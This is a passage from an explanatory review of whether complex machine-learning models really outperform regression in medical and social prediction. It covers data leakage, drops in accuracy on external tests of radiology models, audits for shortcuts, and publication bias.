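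The study also shows how much a residual depends on the baseline. Swedish health authorities recommend follow-up for people who have recently broken a bone. A fracture in the past year predicts hip fracture within two years with an AUC of only 0.55, compared with 0.88 for DeepSurv. The deep model beats current practice by 0.33, but a Cox model achieves nearly all of that gain.

Even the 0.02 difference has not been tested externally, because everyone in the study lived in Sweden and appeared in the same registers. The number of prescriptions in the past year was among the most important inputs to the smaller network, so part of its accuracy reflects what doctors had already noticed.

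Newer types of model have widened the gap a little. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables, from health records to genetic data. Foundation models for tables did best as a group, with at least one in the top five on 88 of the tables. No linear model was among the ten with the best average ranks. Those ten ranged from foundation models to boosted decision trees, but the differences among them were not statistically significant.

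The team rescaled the scores on each table so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. The top foundation model averaged 0.865 and a plain linear model 0.538. An elastic net, which is also a weighted sum of the inputs, averaged 0.765. Its training discourages large weights, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns. The elastic net therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the plain model and the foundation model while keeping the same readable form. The rescaled scores don't show how large the remaining gap is in practice, because the worst model on a table gets 0 and the best gets 1 even if all the models have AUCs between 0.80 and 0.82.

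Reviews of single conditions give mixed results. In *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review of stroke models, regression models scored 0.83 on average and machine learning models 0.81, but the machine learning scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reports AUCs of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression in external testing. Only two of the six externally tested studies used machine learning, and the difference could be due to chance.

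A tie in a small study doesn't prove that two models are equally good. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, a 2026 study of 78 patients, logistic regression reached 0.881 and the best complex model 0.885. The paper calculates that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.031 or more, and it warns against treating the result as evidence of equivalence.

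### Civil wars and leakage

The reviews of clinical tables mostly relied on published scores. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) repeated the analyses in one field, civil war prediction. Several papers there had claimed that complex models were far better than logistic regression at predicting war from facts such as a country's income, poverty rate and form of government.

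Kapoor and Narayanan's systematic search found 124 papers, 12 of which focused on prediction, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were superior. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of those papers. In the fourth, the lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

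One team filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the training data contained information from the test cases. Two teams reused a dataset with a similar problem, and one used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. The leakage affected the regressions too, but the complex models gained more from it, which gave them a lead.

Four failures out of four is striking, but it is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. Even if only half of such claims were wrong, four randomly chosen claims would all fail one time in 16. The complex models were mainly combinations of decision trees, so the result applies to flexible models in general more than to deep learning.

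Nine of the 12 papers also gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons, so chance could not be ruled out. One paper's test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and did not perform significantly better than the simpler models it was supposed to beat.

Kapoor and Narayanan also sorted leakage into the eight types mentioned earlier. Some examples in the table are theirs and others are invented.

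| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test a model on the cases that trained it |
| Preparing training and test data together | They fill gaps in the training data with averages that include the test cases |
| Selecting inputs on all the data | They pick the best 20 of 1,000 blood markers using every patient, then test on some of the same patients |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test data |
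| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs |
| Information from the future | A model trains on wars from 2010 and predicts wars in 2005 |
| Related cases | Slides from one patient are in both the training and test data |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

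The last type is broad enough to include some shortcuts. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is the 2018 pneumonia study, in which networks trained on one hospital's images did worse on another's because the hospitals produce images slightly differently.

A 2023 survey of earlier reviews found 294 papers affected by data leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Twenty of the listed reviews also give the number of papers they checked, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 (55%). The rate ranged from 15% in a neuroimaging review to 100% in two small reviews, and was 91% in a review of 171 papers on predicting court decisions.

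The 55% is not the share of machine learning papers with false results. Researchers tend to review a field when they suspect a problem there, and the list includes 48 of the 71 clinical studies from the 2019 review, some of which were merely unclear about their test procedure. A model can also still beat its baseline once the leakage is corrected. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some errors. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their survey as a lower bound on the number of affected papers, not as a coherent sample.

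### Images and sound in external tests

Hu and colleagues doubt that complex models add much on clinical tables, but accept that these models are clearly superior on medical images and text. A regression can't do much with raw pixels, so a deep model has more room to improve on it. But images and recordings also contain many more traces of where they came from than tables do.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 deep models that researchers had tested both internally and externally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

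| Change in the external test | Models |
|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 (81%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 (49%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 (24%) |

The reviewers found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another 2022 review, reports similar results for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. A 6% loss would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.85.

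Most radiology models lose some performance at a new hospital, but few of those with published external tests lose as much as the early COVID-19 models did. In *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022), for example, a model scored 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that whether a model stays accurate on new groups depends on the type of data it uses. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* describes a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers, and a handwriting model whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages not in its training data. Models that used brain scans mostly kept their accuracy.

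An average can hide how widely models vary in external tests. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), models caught on average 92% of cases in studies with only internal tests and 90% in studies with external ones. These were different models, so the two-point gap doesn't measure how much any model's detection rate fell on external data. The review also estimated that the next externally tested model could catch from 32% to 99% of cases.

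Some models score higher in an external test. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a 2026 review on an eye cancer, describes one whose score rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because growths turned cancerous at a different rate in the new patients. Yu and colleagues advise caution about such gains because leakage or an unrepresentative set of outside patients can produce them.

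A model's performance can also fall within the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two datasets from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from almost a year later. The disease, the patients or the way staff took the images may have changed in the meantime.

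These reviews also report only the deep model's score, not its lead over a baseline. Suppose a network falls from 0.80 to 0.75 at a new hospital while a checklist falls from 0.70 to 0.65, because the new patients are harder to tell apart. The network has lost a sixth of its advantage over guessing (0.50), but it still leads the checklist by 0.10. If the checklist had stayed at 0.70, that lead would have halved.

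### The audited cases side by side

The studies in the earlier sections went beyond a routine external test, or had a specific reason to suspect a shortcut. A simple way to compare them is to calculate how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained after the control:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{after}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{before}} - 0.5}$$

| Study | Task | Control | Before | After | Share kept |
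|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Ancestry from breast cancer slides | Hospitals kept separate | 0.798 | 0.507 | 2% |
| Badgeley and colleagues | Hip fracture, New York model | Matching | 0.78 | 0.52 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, COVIDx | External test | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 | 14–22% |
| Coppock and colleagues | COVID-19 from speech | Matching | 0.846 | 0.619 | 34% |
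| DeGrave and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, Dataset I | External test | 0.992 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Shenouda and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays | Second dataset, same institution | 0.76 | 0.67 | 65% |
| Dawood and colleagues | TP53 mutation, breast cancer | Same tumour grade | 0.84 | about 0.73 | 68% |
| Zech and colleagues | Pneumonia, pooled hospitals | External test | 0.931 | 0.815 | 73% |
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Collapsed lung | Only cases without drains | 0.87 | 0.77 | 73% |
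| Zhang and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, Henry Ford | External test | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 | 89–104% |
| Badgeley and colleagues | Hip fracture, Adelaide model | Matching | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% |

The share of extra accuracy that survives scrutiny ranges from almost none to all of it, even for the same task. One hip fracture model kept 7% of its extra accuracy, and the other kept 100%. Among the COVID-19 X-ray models, those whose positive and negative cases came from separate sources lost the most.

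Averaging the last column would be a mistake, because the share depends heavily on the control. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients only on age and sex, the New York model kept 93% of its advantage. It kept 61% when they matched on all patient traits, and 7% when they also matched on the hospital process. The speech model kept 92% when Coppock and colleagues tested it on people who had joined later, but 34% after matching on symptoms. A high share may therefore mean only that the control was weak. This applies to some extent to the Adelaide model, for which there were fewer variables to match on.

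The controls also remove different things. Matching can remove legitimate evidence along with the shortcuts, while an external test leaves in place any shortcut the hospitals share. Restricting the test to patients without chest drains changes which cases the model has to detect.

Pooling datasets can inflate a model's score before the control is applied. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses the term "AUC paradox" for cases where a model scores higher on two datasets combined than on either one alone. This happened in the pneumonia study, so the 27% loss in Indiana overstates how much worse the network did there.

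Several of the figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for the New York model's matched AUC is 0.46 to 0.58, so the share that survives could be anywhere from zero to 29%. The ancestry result is an extreme case, since the average drop in that study was much smaller.

The share of its advantage over guessing that a model keeps does not measure its remaining advantage over an interpretable baseline. The speech model kept a third of its advantage over guessing but still did worse than a questionnaire in a realistic population. The model for TP53 mutations kept two thirds, and part of what it lost might have come from tumour grade. To find out how often extra accuracy survives, researchers would have to apply the same controls to the baseline and report the difference, which few of these studies did.

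### Which models people choose to audit

The table overrepresents suspect deep models, because an audit takes months and researchers usually start with models they already distrust. DeGrave and colleagues chose COVID-19 datasets whose design was close to the worst possible, and Coppock and colleagues knew of concerns that earlier audio results would not hold up in practice. This selection makes deep models look worse than they are.

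DeGrave and colleagues partly avoided the problem. According to Physics World, they designed their main model to represent those in dozens of published studies, so their findings apply to a common way of building COVID-19 models. But they still chose the field because its data looked suspect.

Selection by journals and authors favors high scores. Of the 93 audio papers that Coppock and colleagues found, 75 reported an AUC or similar score above 0.75. Teams whose models failed may never have written a paper. Kapoor and Narayanan add that findings that fail to replicate get more citations than findings that replicate, so the most impressive scores can be among the least reliable.

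Publishing only the best results can make scores fall in external tests even when no model uses a shortcut. Suppose 100 teams build models that all have a true AUC of 0.75, but their test sets are small, so the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. If only scores above 0.80 are published, about 11 teams publish, with an average score of 0.82. When someone tests those 11 models on large new datasets, the average falls to 0.75, a drop of 0.07 that comes entirely from luck in the first test.

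External tests also have a selection problem, because most models are never tested externally. *Radiology artificial intelligence* found external validation in 31% of the studies it reviewed, and the lupus review found it in nine of 29. Teams that doubt their model may be less willing to test it elsewhere or to publish a bad result. If so, the typical untested model would lose more performance on external data than the 86 models Yu and colleagues reviewed. Yu and colleagues name publication bias as a possible limitation of their results.

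None of these studies audited a representative sample of deep models. For tabular data, the 2019 review comes closest, since it covered every eligible paper the reviewers could find from a 20-month period, but they relied on published scores. Kapoor and Narayanan reran analyses themselves, but only for 12 papers in one field. The researchers who audited image and sound models selected particular models to test.

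For tables of recorded facts, the evidence suggests that a complex model's lead over a good regression is usually between zero and about 0.03 when the comparison is fair, with exceptions in both directions. For images and sound, the range is too wide to be much use in judging any particular model. Half of the externally tested radiology models lost less than 0.05, so most of them may rely mainly on real signs of disease, though many may instead rely on cues such as chest drains, which would also help them at the new hospital.

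Auditors could estimate the share of deep models' leads that survive to within about ten percentage points, much more precisely than is now possible, by checking a random sample of 100 published claims. For each claim, they would improve the baseline, match patients on how staff had handled them, and test both models at a new hospital. The main obstacle would be access to records of scanners, departments and orders, which many public image collections leave out.
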